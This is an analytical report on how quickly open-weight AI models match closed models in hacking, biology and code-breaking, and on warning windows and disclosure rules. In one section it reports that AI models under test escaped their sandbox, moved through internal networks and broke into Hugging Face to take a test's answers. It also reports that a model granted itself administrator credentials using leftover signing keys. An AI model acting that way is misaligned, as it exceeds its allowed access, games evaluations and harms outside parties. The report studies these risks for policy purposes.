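When refusals are the only obstacle, R is close to zero. Many people lack the skill or incentive to remove refusals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. With larger models, more dangerous ability may therefore become available almost immediately after release.

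Some open-weight models will attempt exploits and attacks without being altered. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not prevent this, so its failures on ExploitBench came from a lack of capability.

When a model lacks the skill, R depends on the attackers' data, computing power and expertise, and for many groups it may be so long that the next open-weight release comes first. Outsiders cannot observe how long a secret retraining project takes, but the time between a developer's successive models gives a rough idea of what is possible. Z.AI trained the GLM-5.2 base further to produce GLM-5.3, which is far better at building exploits, and published the two models' weights 73 days apart. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in about 100 days.

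In both cases, the published model could support much more hacking ability than its first test scores showed. Another team with comparable data and computing power could have started bringing out that ability as soon as it had the weights. The 73 and 100 days don't measure R directly, though. Z.AI and Moonshot may have begun the extra training before they published the earlier models, and their staff already knew those models and had the software to train them. A criminal group would probably need much longer, if it could do the work at all, but a state with its own AI laboratories might not.

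Testers who score each open-weight model only at release can miss abilities it gains through later retraining. A group might privately finish retraining a copy weeks before any developer publishes a model with the same score. That group's victims would then have less warning than the published lag suggests.

A worst-case test before release gives some protection against this because it estimates how capable a well-equipped group could make the model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat safety tests after any important change to a model's training or tools. Once the weights are public, other people can make such changes without telling the developer. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for altered copies on public hosting sites, but a group that retrains a model for its own attacks has no reason to post it there.

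## Biological thresholds: precautions on closed models while open models pass the same scores

To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, developers rely on written questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. Nobody can safely test this directly, as a tester can with a software exploit by running it against a copy of the target. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a closed model because the results of such tests no longer clearly showed whether it could provide that help. Open-weight models have since passed some of the same scores, generally without their developers announcing similar precautions.

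### What Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of protections it had never used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) ties the standard to a capability threshold, which a model reaches if it could "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

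Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold, but said it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections. It explained that this was enough to require them under its policy, because the higher standard also applies to a model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It added that it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

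In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is safely below the threshold, but a good result proves little. A rule-in test is much harder, usually involves human volunteers, and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
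|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
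| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning exercise, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, but every participant's plan still contained critical failures. The ratio between the two averages was just inside the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, and with so few people it could easily have fallen outside it.

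The decision also involved judgement. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% line on both virology tasks, but Anthropic judged it below the threshold overall and gave it only the ordinary protections.

Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 4 that target a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for what the classifiers miss, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. Anthropic also made the model's weights harder to steal with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

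### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, on 17 July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did "not have definitive evidence" of such an ability. It applied the rating because its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and several small improvements might together have brought the new one to that level. OpenAI used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking in August. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the company for acting before it had proof.

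ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. On questions about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio gave it ten advanced questions that required thorough literature searches, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside specialists thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

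OpenAI then gave quizzes on two biological agents to people with scientific training outside biology. On one quiz, participants averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The study could detect only a large effect. It also tested the safeguards of a pre-release version, so low scores could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

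OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical help with risky biology. Two monitors also checked every conversation. The first picked out anything about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, determined whether the user could see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI could ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. Before launch, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them.

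The dates of these two decisions therefore show when each company stopped being confident that its model lacked the ability. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model had it.

### Why a general score cannot date a biological ability

Epoch AI's general index gives a rough idea of when open-weight models caught up. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty in each score.

| Model | Weights | Release date | Score | Range |
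|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Closed | 24 February 2025 | 142.0 | 139.5–148.5 |
| o3 | Closed | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 22 May 2025 | 143.4 | 140.4–150.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |

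Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking beat Opus 4's score 64 days after Opus 4 came out. The nearest stand-in for ChatGPT agent is o3, a model from the same family. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score 194 days after ChatGPT agent's launch.

But the index doesn't rank the closed models in the order their developers' biological assessments suggest. Sonnet 3.7 scored only 1.3 points below Opus 4, yet Anthropic had judged it far enough below the threshold to need no extra protection. OpenAI's o3 scored almost four points above Opus 4, and OpenAI had not rated it High. An index that doesn't separate the closed models that triggered precautions from those that didn't can't show when an open-weight model reached the level that triggers them. An open-weight developer can also raise its model's score by training for mathematics and programming, without teaching the model anything about growing cells.

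### Open-weight models on biology tests

More direct evidence comes from SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and failed experiments. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A score of 33% is higher than the median expert's, even though the experts answered questions in their own fields.

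Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, all of which scored at least 43.2%. One was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published on 5 August 2025, 75 days after the release of Opus 4. Because published weights do not change, a test in 2026 can show what a model downloaded in 2025 could already do.

The lag is much longer if the target is a leading closed model's score. SecureBio measured 56.2% for a pre-release OpenAI model. Only Opus 4 had scored higher, and its score covered only the questions it answered, which were fewer than half. In Reflection AI's tests, only two open-weight models exceeded 56.2%, Kimi K3 (59.3%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (59%). Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, about 14 months after Opus 4 came out. The 14-month figure is rough because the two organisations ran the test separately and the questions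 Opus 4 answered may have been unusually easy or hard for it.

Neither date necessarily marks the arrival of a dangerous ability. Anthropic still considered Sonnet 3.7 safe to release with ordinary protections when that model had also beaten the expert average on virology questions. Written tests can show that a model knows what a specialist knows, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge.

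An open-weight model had probably overtaken Claude Opus 4 in biology by 16 June 2026, when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that SaferAI estimated GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks. Those two closed models came out in April 2026, eleven months after Opus 4. The inference assumes that closed models made more than minimal progress in biology during those eleven months.

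CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biological requests. The model complied more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could have counted as much as a correct one. The results therefore describe the model's safeguards and don't show when the underlying ability arrived.

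OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss suggests that open-weight models may have crossed the threshold much earlier than June 2026. In external biology tests, the retrained model was about level with o3, and ChatGPT agent was only a small step up from o3. An open-weight model was therefore close to OpenAI's precautionary threshold within weeks of the company setting it.

### Whether models help novices in a laboratory

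The largest laboratory trial took place that same summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. Participants had no teacher or written protocols. Seventy-six, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, with the safety classifiers off.

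Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. That result narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps in the procedures.

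Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but no benefit is still plausible. The top of the interval is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable in its planning exercise, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared success rates in a laboratory.

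The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may have missed much of what the models could do. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so more skilled users would not have solved every problem.

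Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, after a much smaller study of its own. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes that 2024 pilot, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those without it, but all eight did surprisingly well on every task, which suggested that lack of hands-on skill might be a weaker barrier than many had thought. The larger trial suggests this holds for cell culture but not for harder procedures. UK AISI is more worried, and Transformer, reporting on its findings, says AI is making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices.

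### An unannounced crossing, or an unproven one

Open-weight models arguably crossed the biological threshold within months, and nobody announced it. The argument is strongest if the threshold is the point at which Anthropic or OpenAI would have taken precautions. Open-weight models had probably reached Opus 4's level by June 2026, and some may have come close in the summer of 2025.

The reason for this silence is that open-weight developers often judge a model's risk relative to similar models that are already available. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly concludes that releasing an open model for programming is unlikely to create additional catastrophic risk. Both conclusions could be correct even if every model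 in the comparison were already past Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic adds protections unless it can show that a model is safely below a fixed threshold, whereas a developer using the relative standard can publish a model's weights if comparable ones are already available.

*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that biosecurity work should focus at least as much on open weights as on access to closed models. Its case is strong on monitoring and refusals, but weaker on its claim that fine-tuning on specialist material can make a model dramatically more capable in dangerous areas, because OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss and got only modest gains in biological skill.

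On the other reading, the closed-model decisions of 2025 were precautions against an ability that nobody had demonstrated. If so, an open-weight model that matched Opus 4 might not have been dangerous. The laboratory trial supports this view, since people using Opus 4 and its rivals without classifiers gained little measurable benefit. But the trial can't rule out a larger benefit for someone more persistent or better at using the models. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which came out a year later and which people can now download.

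The two readings can both be true. Open-weight models may have reached the scores that worried Anthropic and OpenAI, and those scores may still have been too low to matter.

Testers could find out when open-weight models caught up with Opus 4 by giving it and the open-weight models of 2025 the same biology tests, with refusals removed from all the models. Anthropic's planning exercise and virology tasks would be the most useful tests, because the company has already said which scores would worry it. The open-weight models are still available, but only Anthropic can supply a version of Opus 4 without safeguards.

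A larger laboratory trial would be needed to find out whether that level was dangerous. One group would use only the internet, one a closed model without safeguards and one an open-weight model without refusals. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, the trial would need roughly 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, using the standard formula and the kind of one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used. Their groups were about a sixth of that size. If both AI groups clearly outperformed the internet group, the ability would be real and already publicly available. If neither did, even after good training in how to use the models, the precautions of 2025 would look early for the models they covered.

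## Unreleased models and the length of the true lead

Most comparisons of open and closed models measure the lead from the date a closed model goes on sale or reaches selected customers. They leave out any model that only its developer uses, even if it is the most capable. In December 2026, two companies revealed that unreleased models had made discoveries that concern almost everyone who uses the internet.

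### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public.

Cryptography keeps payments and messages secret and lets computers verify each other's identity. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The new weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no software patch can remove them, and users have to switch to methods built on different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, has already approved such methods in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist a future quantum computer. The two companies said that the new weaknesses don't affect these standards and that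 there was no immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the models had this ability before the announcement. The models were unreleased when the companies tested them, but customers may since have gained access to one of them.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer. They told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the talks began by 22 September,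 the end of summer, officials knew of the danger at least ten weeks before the public did. However, the early talks may have been about general progress rather than these particular weaknesses.

Outsiders had one earlier clue. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, but they showed that a model could contribute to serious research on breaking codes.

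The public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA also told operators of national security systems to list the vulnerable algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

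Much of this work was already under way because of quantum computers. Earlier in 2026, an executive order moved the federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, and Google set itself a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish critical systems sooner. Both companies know what the weaknesses are, so their haste is some of the best public evidence of how serious they think those weaknesses are.

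Everyone else had to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several specialists' theories. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the target might be 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web relies on. Matthew Prince, whose company, Cloudflare, had been briefed, advised people to assume both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method, were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed switch, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

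A vague warning is more useful here than it would be for an ordinary software flaw, because the same remedy covers every algorithm under suspicion. But it doesn't help a hospital with old equipment decide which systems to replace first, and it tells rival researchers that there is something to find. The remedy is also a little less certain than it was, because separate research that Anthropic published on 30 November weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The company reported no practical break, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run.

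Whether the warning came early enough depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weaknesses. In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), an unnamed source mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days from the government's announcement is 2 March 2027, up to four months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their switch. If counted from the discoveries themselves, the 90 days would end earlier and may already have passed. This calculation is pessimistic, since a model with the same general ability may not make the same discovery, and an attack may need more computing power than most groups could obtain.

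### Astra: a warning within a day

OpenAI told the public about its Astra model much sooner. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the company announced that the unreleased model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest capability threshold for hacking. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests.

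A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first acted because it could not show that Astra was safely below the threshold, the same reason for acting as with Opus 4 and biological weapons in 2025. This time stronger evidence soon followed, and OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, after Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. In a separate test it had combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. The released model later broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

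The phased release began on 3 September, starting with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Outsiders therefore had 27 days' notice of a possible Critical ability before any customer could use the model. They knew roughly what kind of danger to expect, but not which systems Astra could attack.

OpenAI delayed both release and training, which affect its lead differently. Delaying a release makes the lead look shorter to outsiders without changing it, while pausing training shortens it because competitors can keep going. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company held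 back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also began monitoring much more of its internal work, and estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. A public comparison would not have shown any of this at the time, because the models had no release date.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had paused that training after an accident in July. Its staff were running the hacking test ExploitGym on models with reduced refusals and no production classifiers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They guessed that Hugging Face might store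 the test's solutions, broke into its systems using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its production database.

OpenAI (2026) identified two kinds of model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Sol was already publicly available when OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the incident on 21 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, and has since deactivated and encrypted it. The prototype did most of the damage, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

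Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reports that in a separate test inside OpenAI, an internal model from the same family as Astra found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself a new administrator credential. OpenAI later built a test with traps based on this incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of attempts, and Astra did so in none.

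Hugging Face had no warning about the prototype, because nobody outside OpenAI had reason to know it existed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had begun to contain it before OpenAI's team made contact. No criminal had access to the model, so by the measures used for misuse, its capability had not arrived. But the danger of accidents like this begins when the developer first runs the model with tools and some route to the outside world, so delaying the model's release does nothing to prevent them. After later tests, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but its staff had deliberately left them off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

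### How long developers have held models back

Few developers publish the date on which their staff first used a model. The known dates give these intervals.

| Model | Earliest known date in 2026 | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February: staff begin using it | 7 April, to selected defenders | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 August: OpenAI announces its mathematical results | 3 September, to businesses first | At least 32 |
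| OpenAI's research prototype | July: takes part in the Hugging Face break-in | Never | No end date |
| Models behind the cryptography findings | Withheld | Unknown | Unknown |

Astra's true figure must be higher than 32 days, since the model had solved the mathematical problems before OpenAI announced the solutions. Both measured intervals also end at a limited release. Anthropic first sold comparable hacking ability to the public on 9 June, as Fable 5 with safeguards, and by then it had used a model of roughly that class internally for up to 105 days.

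These intervals would add a lot to a short lag. Raschka measured 64 days from the release of Fable 5.1 to the weights date of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic has not said when its staff began using Fable 5.1, but if it held the model back for 32 to 42 days, the lag from first internal use would be 96 to 106 days, or a half to two-thirds longer. A hold of 105 days would make the lag 169 days, but that seems less likely because Fable 5.1 came out only 84 days after Fable 5, so Anthropic would have needed to have Fable 5.1 before it released Fable 5. Adding 42 days to a six-month hacking lag would lengthen it by less than a quarter.

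The correction could be larger if the first model to reach a score never went on sale. OpenAI's prototype was more capable than Sol, the company's best public model at the time. A later model may have been the first on the market with the prototype's abilities, but that model's internal history would not show when OpenAI first had them. To find the real start date, a researcher would need the test results of every serious internal model at every leading laboratory.

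### Comparing internal models with internal models

Adding only the closed developer's delay exaggerates the lead, because open-weight developers also finish their models before they publish them. If h_closed is the time between a closed model first reaching a score internally and its public release, and h_open is the same interval for the open-weight model up to its weights date, then

internal lead = public lag + h_closed − h_open

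Suppose a closed developer holds its model for three months and an open-weight developer holds its model for one. The dates are invented.

| Event | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have a model that reaches the score | 1 January | 1 July |
| Outsiders can use or download it | 1 April | 1 August |

The public lag is four months, from 1 April to 1 August. The internal lead is six months, from 1 January to 1 July. This equals the public lag plus the three months the closed developer held its model before release, minus the one month the open-weight developer held its own. Counting from the closed developer's internal date to the open-weight model's weights date gives seven months, but this assumes the open-weight developer built and published its model on the same day. If the open-weight developer had held its model for five months instead of one, and published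 on the same date, the internal lead would be only two months.

Open-weight developers hold models back, though the known periods are short. Z.AI had GLM-5.3's test scores at least 14 days before it published the weights, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before anyone could download it. These are minimum figures, because both companies had to train and test the models before announcing them. Moonshot also had a version of K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts, that was better at hacking than the one it released.

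Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights 185 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, but it announced the model's scores after 171 days. Even 171 days probably overstates the lead, because Z.AI must have had GLM-5.3 before announcing it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, subtracting the known 12 days from the estimate of 96 to 106 days leaves 84 to 94. If Moonshot had the finished model for six weeks before publishing it, the internal lead would be close to Raschka's 64 days.

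The true lead is therefore probably longer than the public lag, though judging by the documented cases, by weeks rather than many months. Closed developers have had stronger reasons to delay release, such as the need to build classifiers, test for dangerous abilities and give selected defenders a head start. Open-weight developers win users by publishing soon after a rival's release. Outsiders can only estimate the true lead, but a government with access to both sides' internal test results could measure it.

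### Copying a rival's answers

Withholding a model can also lengthen the lead itself if open-weight developers rely on distillation (training on a closed model's answers), because they can't collect those answers through a public service until the model is released.

In the invented timeline, the effect of a later closed release depends on whether the open-weight developer relies on distillation. Suppose the closed developer releases its model on 1 June instead of 1 April. If the open-weight developer works independently, it still publishes on 1 August, so the public lag falls from four months to two while the internal lead stays at six. Outsiders would think that open-weight models were catching up, when the closed developer had only waited longer to release.

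If the open-weight developer depends entirely on copying the closed model's answers, it cannot begin until 1 June. It then has its own model on 1 September and publishes on 1 October. The public lag stays at four months, but the internal lead grows to eight. The internal lead could therefore grow while the public lag stays the same, or stay the same while the public lag shrinks.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that an open-weight developer can catch up in hacking without copying the leading model directly. It reached the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never sold to the public, and Z.AI trained it by having it practise finding vulnerabilities. Z.AI could have used answers from Fable 5, which came out 66 days before the GLM-5.3 announcement, but Fable 5's classifiers diverted hacking requests to a weaker model. Answers about ordinary programming from Fable 5 or other public models could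 still have helped. An open-weight developer probably falls between the two invented cases, so holding a model back would lengthen the internal lead by less than the delay.

### Theft can end a lead without anyone noticing

A lead also disappears for anyone who steals the weights. The thief gets an unreleased model without its outer safeguards, and could remove the trained-in refusals as easily as from any open-weight model. Public comparisons would still show the same lag, because a spy agency has no reason to publish what it stole.

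In the best-known case at a leading laboratory, an intruder stole designs rather than weights. The intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023 and took details of its technology, according to CryptoSlate, citing the *New York Times*. OpenAI's executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and that no customer data had been taken. The public learned of the theft in July 2024, more than 14 months later. A similar delay after a theft of weights would be longer than most of the lags measured in 2026.

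Laboratories now have more to protect. OpenAI strengthened its protection of model weights after the first Astra tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the cryptography findings. But the July incident raises doubts about how secure the laboratories' systems were in the summer of 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI's own agents obtained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and credentials for several internal systems. Axios does not report that they reached any weights. A skilled outside attacker with a comparable model might have found some of the same openings.

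A mathematical discovery is easier to steal than a model. The weights of a large model fill many disks and take expensive hardware to use, but an employee could memorize the central idea of a new attack. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. This was one reason the government asked the laboratories to stop.

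Anthropic has held back AI-assisted cryptography research since October and Google since November, according to the Reuters report in Geo News. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause. The pause affects one field of research, while the estimated 90-day American lead covers models' general ability, so the two months can't be subtracted from that lead. But a Chinese team that kept working in that field would have gained on Anthropic. Soghoian told Reuters that no country can maintain "a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct this research and who sees the results. Under either view, the public depends on others to learn what the models can do.

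### What developers must disclose before release

Outsiders benefit from a lead only if somebody tells them about it. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day. In the cryptography case, the government had months of private notice, but most of the organisations that need to replace their algorithms had none.

As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of those risks. They must publish a report on a particular model only when they release it. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the law doesn't require developers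 to report a theft before it has caused such harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about theft. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious security breach, including the loss of a model's weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. They also agree to assess risks during development, but their full report on a model is due only when they put it on the European market. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. That notice can come before release, but it concerns the model's size rather than what it has learned to do. Models that a company uses only internally may fall outside these duties.

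The US federal framework for showing advanced models to the government before release is voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official also called OpenAI's decision to tell the administration about the Astra delay voluntary. But the government may have more power in practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

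As originally worded, neither the California law nor the European code would have required OpenAI to tell the public about Astra in August, or either company to announce the cryptography findings in December. Both mainly increase what officials know. Reuters reported that the NSA's latest proposals would go further by giving the agency a first look at any significant AI-assisted discovery in code-breaking, but could not establish whether the NSA's rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. A first look could help the government prepare its own systems sooner, but hospitals, banks and foreign governments would still have to wait until it decided to tell them.

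## Which two dates should bound the warning window

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told anyone else, so a federal agency got more warning than a hospital did. Anyone who measures the warning window therefore has to decide who must know about the danger for the window to start, and who must have access to the capability for it to end. The last column of the table counts from the first public notice of a capability to the first listed date on which attackers could use it without effective safeguards.

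| Ability | Dates that could open the window | Dates that could close it | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 organisations with Claude Code | Anthropic's public account, November 2025 | Misuse and harm, by mid-September 2025 | None; the notice came about two months late |
| Breaking into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Public releases, November and December 2025 | Misuse and harm, by June 2026 | Less than seven months |
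| Hacking at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 | Public release, February 2026 | GLM-5.2's weights, 16 June 2026 | About four months |
| Building exploits unaided | Internal use, 24 February 2026; announcement, 7 April; public release under safeguards, 9 June | GLM-5.3's weights, 28 August; exploits at about $1,000 each, shown by 29 October | 143 days |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking | Announcement, 7 August 2026; phased release, from 3 September | None known | Still running |
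| Weakening some cryptography now in use | Private talks with the government, from the summer of 2026; public notice, 2 December | None known | Still running |
| Biology at the level of Claude Opus 4 | Announcement and release, 22 May 2025 | Weights of a comparable model, between 5 August 2025 and 16 June 2026 | 75 to 390 days, if that level was dangerous |
| General ability at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 | Public release, 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, 4 November | 64 days |

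In every case where an open-weight model caught up, the public had known about the ability for at least two months. But in the two cases with confirmed harm, the attackers used closed models, so they did not have to wait for an open-weight model.

This doesn't make closed models the greater danger, because harm from private copies of open-weight models is harder to trace and date.

### When the warning starts

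Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why dangerous abilities tend to appear in a few places first and then spread. They write a model's performance p as

p = f(i)

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and f describes how much performance that money buys. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

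In an illustration by Pilz and colleagues, a large developer reaches a dangerous "Capability X" first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last. By then the large developer has a better model, which it may be able to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that this defence may fail in fields that favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

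They call the time before the ability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period", but their summary starts it on the day large developers discover the ability, while their conclusion starts it on the day those developers disclose it. For Mythos Preview, the two dates were up to 42 days apart.

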